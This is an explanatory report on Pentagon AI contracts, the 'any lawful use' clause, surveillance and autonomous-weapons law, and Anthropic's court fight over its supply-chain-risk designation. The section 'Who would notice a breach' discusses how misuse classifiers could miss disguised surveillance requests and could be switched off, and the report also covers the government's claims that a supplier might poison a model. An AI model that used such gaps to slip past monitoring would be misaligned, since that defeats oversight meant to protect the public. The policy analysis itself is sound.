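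All three chatbots on the site are approved for sensitive but unclassified information. ChatGPT Mil is for documents, planning, logistics and administration, including travel forms. This part of the Pentagon's AI work matches OpenAI's mild description of its 2025 deal.

The Pentagon said in May that 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil in five months, writing "tens of millions of prompts" and deploying hundreds of thousands of agents. Over two-fifths of the people who could have used the site did so. The number of prompts is less impressive. Ten million would be about eight per user, or one every three weeks, and even 99 million would be only three or four per user each week.

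Some of those people were also following orders. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* quotes Hegseth as writing that he expected "every member of the department to log in". User counts after an order like that are weak evidence of whether the tools are any good. Warren similarly complained that the Pentagon had offered only usage as proof of success.

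### What the Pentagon has paid

The Pentagon can pay up to $200 million under each of these agreements, which newspapers usually call "$200 million contracts". The amount *obligated*, which the government has legally committed to spend, matters more.

The Pentagon initially obligated $1,999,998 to each company, according to the official notices. As of March 31, 2026, a month after the deal on classified networks, the procurement record for OpenAI gives a total of $1,999,999, an increase of one dollar in nine months.

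The four ceilings add up to $800 million over two years. If the Pentagon paid the full amount, the companies would get $400 million a year, or about 0.04% of its $961.6 billion budget request for 2026. The obligations on record add up to just under $8 million, or about 1% of the ceilings.

The next table compares the same sums with the companies' annual revenue. Anthropic's figure is the $18 billion or more that Fortune (2026) reported it was on track to earn in 2026. OpenAI's and Alphabet's are approximate and cover 2025. xAI's is four times its reported revenue of $107 million for the third quarter of 2025.

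| Company | Yearly revenue | $100 million a year (the full ceiling) | $2 million (the amount obligated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Google's parent | $400 billion | 0.025% | 0.0005% |
| Anthropic | $18 billion | 0.56% | 0.011% |
| OpenAI | $13 billion | 0.77% | 0.015% |
| xAI | $430 million | 23% | 0.47% |

Only xAI stood to earn a large share of its income from its Pentagon contract, assuming the Pentagon paid the full ceiling. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, which was already a major military contractor. The ceiling was worth less than 1% of annual revenue to the two companies that warn most about AI.

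The $8 million is an incomplete total. The records for Google and xAI date from when the contracts were awarded, and Anthropic's dates from August 2025, so the Pentagon may have added money later. Nobody has published the value of the May 2026 agreements. The military also gets AI models through other contractors, such as Palantir and Amazon, and those payments are recorded under the contractors' names.

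At least one other direct contract with OpenAI was larger in money obligated. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, found a $3.5 million agreement to provide "AI platform training" to the military's cyberwarfare command. The HigherGov entry dates it to October 2025 and lists the whole sum as obligated, which is 75% more than was obligated under OpenAI's "$200 million" deal. Poulson describes it as OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government.

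The contract made Cyber Command a customer of OpenAI, whose board Paul Nakasone had joined after leading both Cyber Command and the NSA. That is a good reason to ask whether he had a part in the contract, but Poulson doesn't present evidence that he did. OpenAI didn't answer questions about how it had handled the possible conflict of interest.

Few people noticed, partly because USASpending.gov, the government's main public website for federal spending, doesn't have to list other transaction agreements. Reporters used to find them in another database, but in late February 2026 the government began redirecting that site to one that requires a login. The records aren't perfectly reliable either, since a security researcher inserted fake one-dollar payments to OpenAI to expose a flaw. The Pentagon published the $2 million figures in its own award notices, so they don't depend on that database.

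The companies have meanwhile been selling to the government at a steep discount. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1, according to the GSA (2025), the agency that buys for the rest of the government. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) announced that federal, state, local and tribal governments would get half-price usage and free licences, which normally cost $15 per user per month. At the normal price, licences for a million users would cost $180 million a year.

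The defence income on record is tiny, so it is hard to believe that it drives these companies' safety warnings. Between the end of 2025 and March 2026, while Anthropic was quarrelling with the Pentagon, its projected yearly revenue rose from $9 billion to $19 billion, according to *Financial Times* figures that Poulson cites. That increase was fifty times the maximum value of the contract it lost.

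The charge would be stronger if it were about money the companies hope to earn later. Businesses often give a product away, expecting to charge for it once people depend on it. A prototype agreement can lead to a production contract, and the federal government spends about $140 billion a year on technology. An executive could sensibly accept $2 million now for a chance at part of that spending.

This explains why a company would want the Pentagon as a customer, but it doesn't explain why the company would warn the public that its product might be catastrophic. Google and xAI got the same contract ceiling despite having quite different reputations for safety. Anthropic, which had the strongest reputation for safety, gave up as much as $198 million in further payments when it refused the Pentagon's terms.

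Besides money, a military contract gives the companies briefings, test data and a say in the Pentagon's plans, none of which appears in a spending database. Critics who worry about influence would learn more from the information-sharing clause than from the $200 million.

### Behind the redactions

The blacked-out and unreleased text covers several of the questions that matter most.

| Hidden or unreleased | What it could settle |
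|---|---|
| Deliverables added to later versions | What the Pentagon was buying by early 2026 |
| "System Oversight" in OpenAI's amendment | Whether OpenAI can detect and stop a forbidden use |
| The February 27 text on Mission Models | Whether the Pentagon got fewer refusals in some other form |
| Google's and xAI's earlier agreements on classified networks | Whether they accepted weaker limits than OpenAI |
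| The May 2026 agreements | The price, and whether all eight companies have the same terms |

Some of this secrecy is justified. A list of the tasks that Central Command gives to an AI model could help an enemy mislead it. It is less obvious why the public shouldn't know whether a company may audit how the military uses its product.

The government cited military secrecy and confidential business information as reasons for its redactions. Only the government can release military secrets, but confidential business information belongs to the company. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2019, officials can generally withhold such information if the company keeps it private and gave it to them on the understanding that they would too. In those cases, a company that wanted the public to see its terms could tell the government so. Evans told The Intercept that OpenAI's restrictions are "reflected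 in our signed agreement", and OpenAI has published some of the wording. Anthropic, Google and xAI didn't answer questions about their contracts.

The secrecy matters more because Congress has not passed detailed rules for military AI. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, judged that President Biden's rules on managing the risks were already inadequate and that President Trump might weaken them further. Without detailed rules from Congress, the Pentagon and its suppliers increasingly decide through purchase negotiations what military AI may do. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government procurement, calls this "regulation by contract" in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) and doubts that it is a good way to govern surveillance or autonomous weapons. Members of Congress can read a law before they vote on it, but in July 2026 Warren was still asking the Pentagon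 for the text of contracts announced two months earlier.

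## Company limits on military use and the "any lawful use" clause

Because Congress has set few rules for military AI, a supplier's own rules can matter a lot. AI companies publish usage policies that ban certain uses of their models, and some of these policies once banned all military work. The companies had already dropped many of these limits by January 2026, when the Pentagon told its officials to stop accepting them.

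### How the companies' bans changed

Google made the best-known retreat from military work. In 2018 it was supplying image recognition to Project Maven, a Pentagon program for searching drone video. Hays (2024) recalls in *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies* that Google insisted the software was only for "non offensive purposes". More than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying the company "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons but allowed other work for armed forces.

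Between January 2024 and February 2025, four companies loosened their rules.

| Company and date | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | Banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" | Told users not to "develop or use weapons", with no mention of the military |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | Banned use for "censorship or surveillance purposes" | Kept the ban, but let selected agencies do "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis" |
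| Meta, November 2024 | Banned "military, warfare" uses of its Llama models | Kept the ban, but let US agencies and their contractors use Llama for "defense and national security applications" |
| Google, February 2025 | Ruled out weapons, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | Promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law" |

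OpenAI's new policy still banned weapons but permitted every other kind of military work. In December 2024 the company agreed to help Anduril, a weapons manufacturer, improve its defences against drones. Anthropic made its exceptions by contract, so the public could read the general policy but not the terms each agency received.

Meta's ban had been hard to enforce because anyone can download Llama. Days before Meta announced its exception, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with military ties had built an intelligence tool on an older Llama model.

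Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who had twice signed public statements against autonomous weapons, co-wrote Google's announcement. He argued that democracies should lead in AI. Critics blame this race argument for military adoption of AI.

Financial pressure explains these changes better than safety warnings do. Hays points to the enormous cost of building AI and the pressure on companies to show a return. A former defence official told her that companies sometimes try to stay out of lethal work at first, but "once you get in, you want to expand". Google and Meta have warned less about extinction than OpenAI and Anthropic but loosened their rules just as much, and OpenAI and Anthropic took on military work despite their warnings.

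Google's employees protested again in 2026. In the week that the Pentagon announced its agreements for classified networks, hundreds of them asked Pichai to refuse classified work. They feared that people would use Google's AI in "inhumane or extremely harmful ways" without the staff knowing, according to the Miami Herald's *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon*. Google signed an agreement anyway. The 2018 letter had many more signatures, and layoffs since then have made technology workers more cautious about protesting.

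### The instruction of January 2026

In his AI strategy of January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the company's usage policy forbids it. Defense One (2026) explained that AI would then have to meet only the legal standard that applies to military force in general.

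Hegseth also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that, according to the Department of War memorandum, can waive "non-statutory requirements". Many restrictions on military AI are Pentagon policy rather than statute, so officials could in principle waive a restriction one month and describe the use it had prevented as lawful the next.

President Trump went further on June 5. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he told agencies to make sure no company could "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change one without government approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions for up to a year, for example when an operation depends on the supplier. The law firm Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to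 Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) advised companies that these policies would probably become contract requirements.

### Who should set the limits

The government's case is about democratic control. Voters elect the president and Congress, who are responsible for the armed forces, but not the heads of AI companies. Hegseth held that only the Pentagon could set rules for its use of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. During its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions, which Anthropic denied.

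There are also practical arguments against company limits. A commander organising an evacuation under fire can't wait while a company's lawyers decide whether the plan fits a usage policy. Companies also change these policies when it suits them, as all four did within about a year. A supplier that could switch off an army's software in wartime would have a great deal of power, so this argument should matter to anyone who worries that AI companies have too much.

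The first argument for the companies is that they are free to decide what they sell. If the Pentagon dislikes their terms, it can buy from someone else, and it now has eight other suppliers for its classified networks. A developer may also know better than a general how often its model makes mistakes. The most important argument is that legislators wrote the surveillance laws before a machine could read everything the government had collected.

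Six Democratic senators supported contractual limits in letters that Senator Warner's office (2026) published in March. They wrote that setting binding rules was ultimately Congress's job, but until then suppliers could reasonably insist on their own. They called the "any lawful use" standard an "unacceptable reputational risk" for companies, at a time when the Pentagon was sidelining military lawyers over its lethal strikes in Latin America.

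The letters weaken the democratic argument, because senators are elected too and these six wanted the limits. The argument would be much stronger if Congress had debated and legislated where AI should be allowed to kill or spy. Where Congress hasn't, "the law" often means rules that the Pentagon wrote for itself. Emil Michael of the Pentagon told CNBC in May that guardrails were "negotiable" with all the companies, so he didn't treat suppliers' limits as illegitimate in principle either. Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Tale of Three Contracts* called "all lawful use" a highly unusual contract term.

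### What the law permits with one person's data

Suppose that Maya, an American nurse in Ohio, has a weather app on her phone and writes to a cousin in Jordan.

The app records her location every ten minutes, or about 52,000 times a year, and its maker sells the records to a data broker. If the government wanted a week of similar records from her phone company, it would need a warrant, because the Supreme Court decided in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that the Fourth Amendment protects them. The court didn't decide whether agencies may buy such records. The Stored Communications Act stops phone companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process, but it doesn't cover most brokers. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought location data and didn't think it needed a warrant. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not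 For Sale Act, which would have stopped such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

The government can get Maya's messages without choosing her as a target. Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) has let the NSA collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each one. If Maya's cousin is a target, the NSA also gets what Maya writes to him, which is called incidental collection. The law forbids officials to target the cousin as a pretext for reading Maya's messages, and it restricts how long they can keep her messages and who can see them. But they may search the collected messages for her name under certain conditions. In 2024 an amendment to require a warrant for most such searches failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. A federal judge in New York has since ruled that some of the FBI's searches violated the Fourth Amendment. Executive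 Order 12333, which a president can change without Congress, sets the main rules for messages that agencies collect abroad outside FISA.

An AI model then joins the two sets of data. The broker's records don't include Maya's name, but they show one phone that stays overnight at the address she once sent to her cousin and spends the day at the hospital where she works. The model matches the phone to her and can add to her profile that she attends a mosque on Fridays, visited a cancer clinic in March and went to a protest in June. No federal statute specifically requires a warrant to join data the government already holds lawfully. The Privacy Act generally forbids agencies to keep records of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights, but it has exceptions, including one for authorised law enforcement. The Pentagon's rules under Executive Order 12333 require an authorised purpose,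 such as catching spies. An official with such a purpose could probably have the profile made without asking a judge.

AI makes this gap much more important because it makes profiling cheaper. If an analyst needs two days to build one profile, a million profiles would take 8,000 analysts about a year. The need for that much labour used to protect most people from being profiled, even where the law didn't. A model might do the same work for a few dollars a person or less.

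In a July 2026 letter to Hegseth, Warren used "incidental collection" to describe the purchase of huge datasets that include Americans. The term usually refers to intercepted messages, and the two practices have different legal gaps. A ban on buying data wouldn't affect Maya's messages, and the broker could keep selling data under a warrant rule for searching messages.

### What Directive 3000.09 permits

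Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The January 2023 version requires the weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and Warren notes that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using them in war.

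Suppose an officer sends a drone to search a square of desert 20 kilometres wide for half an hour and destroy any missile launcher it finds. The drone's software finds a vehicle, identifies it as a launcher and fires. No rule requires a person to look at the vehicle before the drone fires. The directive does require senior officials to review the weapon before development and again before the armed forces receive it, and the weapon must pass realistic tests. The laws of war also require commanders to distinguish military targets from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm.

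The officer has chosen the place, the time and the kind of target, and that may count as enough judgment. At a United Nations meeting in 2018, the US government said that human judgment didn't require manual control of a weapon and could consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use it. If the officer made the square 200 kilometres wide and let the drone hunt for a week, he or she would know much less about what it might hit. The directive doesn't specify when that would be too little. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, also notes that the standard has lacked a clear definition.

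The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. Some weapons don't need these reviews, such as supervised guns that protect a ship from incoming missiles.

Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days of June 5, or by September 3. Crowell's lawyers thought the update could radically change how the United States uses AI in war. It could also tighten the standard, since the order asks for "deliberate adoption" that respects the chain of command. Either way, if a contract only requires the Pentagon to follow its own policy, changing the policy would change what the contract requires.

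### OpenAI's limits and its contract

OpenAI has published three limits on its work on classified networks, along with some of the contract language behind them. The table compares the limits with that language, using the page OpenAI posted on February 28, 2026, and updated two days later.

| Published limit | Contract language | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No "mass domestic surveillance" | No intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" | Surveillance that somebody can describe as unintentional |
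| No use "to direct autonomous weapons systems" | No independent direction of such weapons where law or policy "requires human control" | Any weapon for which no rule requires human control |
| No "high-stakes automated decisions" | No such decisions where the same authorities require a person's approval | Any decision for which no rule requires approval |

The surveillance limit improved after publication. The original clause ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", which added little to existing law. The March 2 amendment covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through purchased data, so it would bar an official from ordering the profile of Maya from a broker's records, which the law alone might allow. The Pentagon also confirmed that intelligence agencies like the NSA wouldn't use OpenAI's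 services without a new agreement.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave some room for unintended monitoring. If an analyst asked for a map of the cousin's contacts and the model described Maya as one of them, the Pentagon could argue that nobody had set out to monitor her. The amendment also begins with "consistent with applicable laws", a phrase whose meaning lawyers can dispute. Even so, the amendment is a much stronger limit than the one on weapons.

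The weapons clause applies only where some rule requires "human control". Directive 3000.09 requires human *judgment*, which the US government has argued does not require manual control. On a strict reading, the clause may not forbid the drone in the desert, though a reader of OpenAI's list would reasonably expect it to.

A contractual limit that only restates existing law or policy disappears when that law or policy does. If Hegseth cancelled Directive 3000.09, a contract that ruled out any attack a person had not approved would still forbid a drone from making one, but a contract that ruled out only what policy already forbids would not. Trump's memorandum contains a limit of the second kind, a ban on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the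 memorandum's promises about civil liberties as "lip service".

Restating the law in a contract can still be useful. If an official breaks a law that the contract restates, the company may be able to end the contract. Without that term, it might have no legal standing to complain.

OpenAI says that later rule changes wouldn't loosen the limits, because the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". The released text only partly supports this. It cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023, in the sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control refers to law and policy without a date. The years attached to the surveillance statutes, such as 1978 for FISA, are just when Congress passed them. An unreleased clause might also fix the other rules in their current form.

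The company also argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because they run only in data centres, which it calls "cloud-only" deployment. This is an obstacle for a drone that has to keep working after an enemy jams its radio. But a model in a data centre could choose targets and send the coordinates to drones that still had a connection. S. 4697, a bill in the U.S. Congress, defines an autonomous weapon by whether it can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention, a definition that doesn't depend on where the model runs.

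### Who would notice a breach

A company's limits on military use do little on a classified network if nobody outside the chain of command can tell when an official breaks them. OpenAI says it can check compliance itself, using its security-cleared staff and classifiers that flag forbidden requests.

A classifier would probably catch an official's request to track American protesters by name. It would have much more trouble with a request to match two lists of coordinates, because the same task could locate a smuggler in Yemen or a protester in Ohio. To distinguish the two, the classifier would need information about where the data came from and why the official wanted the match.

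An engineer with clearance might know both, but would then have to report the breach without revealing secrets, and OpenAI's managers may not be allowed to hear the details. The engineer could go to the Pentagon's inspector general, who can investigate, but the company might never learn enough to enforce its contract. The six senators asked OpenAI, Amazon and other suppliers how cleared staff could warn company leaders who had no clearance, when a company would tell Congress about unlawful use, and whether any contract limited its right to do so.

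OpenAI had said that it kept "full discretion" over its safeguards and could update its classifiers, but both the classifiers and the updates could also conflict with Trump's memorandum. A classifier that blocks requests prevents use, and updating it could count as a material change. Officials could accept the classifier as part of the system they bought or demand the right to turn it off. If they demanded that right, OpenAI would keep its contract language but lose its best means of enforcing it.

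### Warren's questions and the bills in Congress

Warren asked the Pentagon about many of these gaps and requested answers by July 20, in unclassified form where possible. She asked whether it used AI to analyse bulk data on Americans, to choose which of them to watch, or to select targets for attack. She also asked how it checked AI-produced targeting information, how it decided what level of human judgment was appropriate, and whether the eight companies' contracts allowed "incidental, non-targeted surveillance".

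Two of her questions already had at least partial answers. She asked whether the Pentagon planned to change Directive 3000.09, and Trump had ordered an update a month earlier. She also asked whether OpenAI's terms in May were the same as in February, and OpenAI had told reporters that the May announcement referred to the agreement it had already made. A person familiar with Nvidia's deal said its terms required use consistent with civil liberties, constitutional rights and the law, so they seem to prohibit only what the law already prohibits.

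Congress made more progress on weapons than on surveillance. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a framework for military AI in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to Liang, it would turn the directive's review process into law and require autonomous weapons to have:

- supervision by a human operator
- a way to intervene or stop the weapon
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
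- records of how the system selected its targets

The framework would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and would set up a register of failures and near misses. Most of the framework came from a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) traces a provision on human authority over lethal force to another Democrat, Mark Kelly.

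The committee told the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons. It assigned the Pentagon's independent testing office to check these weapons, although the administration had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, found important gaps in the protection of civilians. Liang adds that the committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills, so it would have done more about military drones than about surveillance at home.

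The Pentagon began planning an Autonomous Warfare Command before the defence bill became law. Hegseth proposed the command in October, and by December officials had set deadlines for organising it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The House had passed its own version of the bill in July. On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators from the two chambers had agreed on, which still needed final votes and the president's signature.

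## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already a military supplier when it refused the "any lawful use" clause. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon had vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of how the relationship broke down, partly because the government had to file its emails with the company.

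### Two limits and a deadline

By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its public one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive hacking, but had always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the two sides had begun to discuss adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot site, and officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction. The company agreed to drop most but kept those two bans.

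From December 4, Dario Amodei argued about the limits by email with Emil Michael of the Pentagon. He thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that legislators hadn't considered when they wrote the law, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for work in which a mistake could kill the wrong people. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

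The argument became public in January, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued his "any lawful use" order and Amodei published an essay calling for limits on AI weapons and surveillance in democracies. The two men met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding under procurement law that a supplier endangers government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats contradicted each other, because the first treated Claude as too dangerous for the government to use and the second treated it as too important to lose.

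Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. The next afternoon, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it.

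The government's whole rationale is in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote afterwards, on March 2. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates this order to March 5, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, dates it to March 6. On March 4, the day Anthropic received Hegseth's letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract language and said he thought they were "very close here".

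### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth based his determination on two laws that let the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. (CCIA is a trade association for technology companies.)

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on Pentagon purchases for national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
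| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit only |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful, by 2–1, September 25 |

Anthropic filed challenges in both courts on March 9. The 2018 law gave it 60 days to file, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026).

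Anthropic won temporary relief from a federal court in San Francisco but not from one in Washington. On March 26 Judge Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. She called the measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", as quoted in JURIST's *US District Judge blocks government ban on Anthropic AI*. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The judges found the questions "novel and difficult", according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). MeriTalk reported that, with the United States at war, they thought keeping judges out of the Pentagon's AI purchases mattered more than one company's financial loss.

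In August, Lin ruled that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and she saw no reason in the evidence to expect sabotage. The company can't see what the Pentagon types into Claude, and it can't alter a model or switch it off once the Pentagon has installed it. Michael told the court on March 17 that Anthropic was reasonably likely to shut Claude off before or during an operation, but he no longer made that claim a week later. By the summer, the government was relying on the risk that Anthropic would poison a future version.

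The government's lawyers argued in July that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to check the way it checks hardware (Huamani 2026, *Judge*). Lin answered that the Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new version before anyone uses it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model that nobody can fully inspect.

Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law and the Pentagon's own rules require. He was supposed to consider less drastic measures and tell Congress why they wouldn't work, but Lin found no sign that he had. The under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael did it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with the company he was assessing.

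In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law much more broadly. In their view, "manipulate" can mean simply to control how a product works, "deny" can mean to decline to allow a use, and the supplier doesn't need a bad motive. Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He didn't think it mattered that Anthropic has no remote off switch, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't use the old one forever.

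Suppose a manufacturer sells the army trucks that can't go faster than 90 kilometres an hour, and states the limit in the contract. Hardly anyone would call that sabotage, but the manufacturer controls how the truck works and declines to allow a use of it. On Katsas's reading, that could make the manufacturer a supply chain risk if the defense secretary had grounds to think the limit endangered national security.

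Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented for roughly this reason. The word "manipulate" ends a statutory list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she thought it should also mean something hostile and deceptive. In her view, the law wasn't meant for a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. An analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, had reached a similar conclusion soon after Hegseth's announcement. It accepted that Claude raised some real concerns about supplier reliability but found that the designation went beyond the statute.

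Henderson's reading is more natural because the list begins with sabotage. Katsas can reply that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 when it could have copied "an adversary" from the older law. He wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, so both rulings on what the statutes mean can stand.

### Punishment or a failed negotiation

The judges disagreed about why the government acted. In the D.C. Circuit's opinion, which Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length, Katsas accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he saw no connection between the two. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it the 2025 contract. Officials also kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and acted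 only once he had rejected the contract term.

Lin reviewed the same weeks and found retaliation. In his memorandum, Michael wrote that the risk from Anthropic had grown because the company was using the talks for its own "public relations" and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody in the government had recorded a concern about supply chain risk before the dispute became public. Michael's friendly email of March 4 also made her doubt that he considered the company a saboteur.

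Katsas has the better argument about what set off the designation. It is hard to imagine Hegseth blacklisting Anthropic if it had signed on February 27. Lin thought he might have done so anyway, because the government's lawyers later said the company could secretly alter a model regardless of its contract terms. But an argument lawyers made months later is weak evidence of what Hegseth would have done in February.

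Lin has the better argument about the size of the penalty. A customer who can't agree terms with a supplier usually buys from somebody else, but that doesn't explain why the Treasury and the federal housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why a firm that sells boots to the army should have to stop using it to answer customers' emails. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on all business with contractors. Its lawyers also said that the section 3252 designation didn't stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Katsas didn't have to explain the wider bans, because his court was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain.

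The two courts also placed the burden of proof differently. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. Lin asked whether speech was a substantial reason for the measures, then required the government to prove that it would have taken them anyway. This difference can decide the case when officials probably acted both because of the speech and for other reasons.

The courts also differed on whether the government should have warned Anthropic first. Lin held that the company had a right to see the government's reasons and respond before it lost its eligibility for federal work. Anthropic received the determination itself only on March 19, according to its Washington brief (Anthropic, 2026). Katsas thought the need for speed justified hearing from the company only afterwards. He also treated any error under the 2018 law as harmless, because Anthropic then objected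 and Hegseth rejected its objections on June 3.

### What is in force

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under section 4713 | In force |
| Designation under section 3252 | Lin set it aside |
| Trump's order to every federal agency | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on all business between contractors and Anthropic | Lin blocked it |

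A company that builds both fighter jets and airliners can't use Claude on its Pentagon contracts but can use it on the airliners. Civilian agencies may buy Claude, though Lin's ruling doesn't require them or the Pentagon to do so. After Lin ruled against the government, Michael stressed the part of the dispute that the government had won, writing that Anthropic was still a designated risk at the Pentagon and for the defence industry, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

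Appeals could change either half. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case it had lost before a three-judge panel. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also warned that American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. As of November 20, the court had not ruled on the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

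The government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides asked that court to wait for the ruling in Washington. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, Axios expected the government to appeal her August decision as well.

### Moving off Claude

The Pentagon didn't wait for the appeals before moving classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that the work on Maven, the targeting and intelligence system that Palantir runs, had moved months earlier.

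The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude would have fallen around September 2, so it was slightly late. It doesn't appear to have announced that it finished by October. Still, most of the move away from Claude was over before the D.C. Circuit ruled. If Anthropic eventually wins, it will regain the right to compete for work that its rivals will already be doing.

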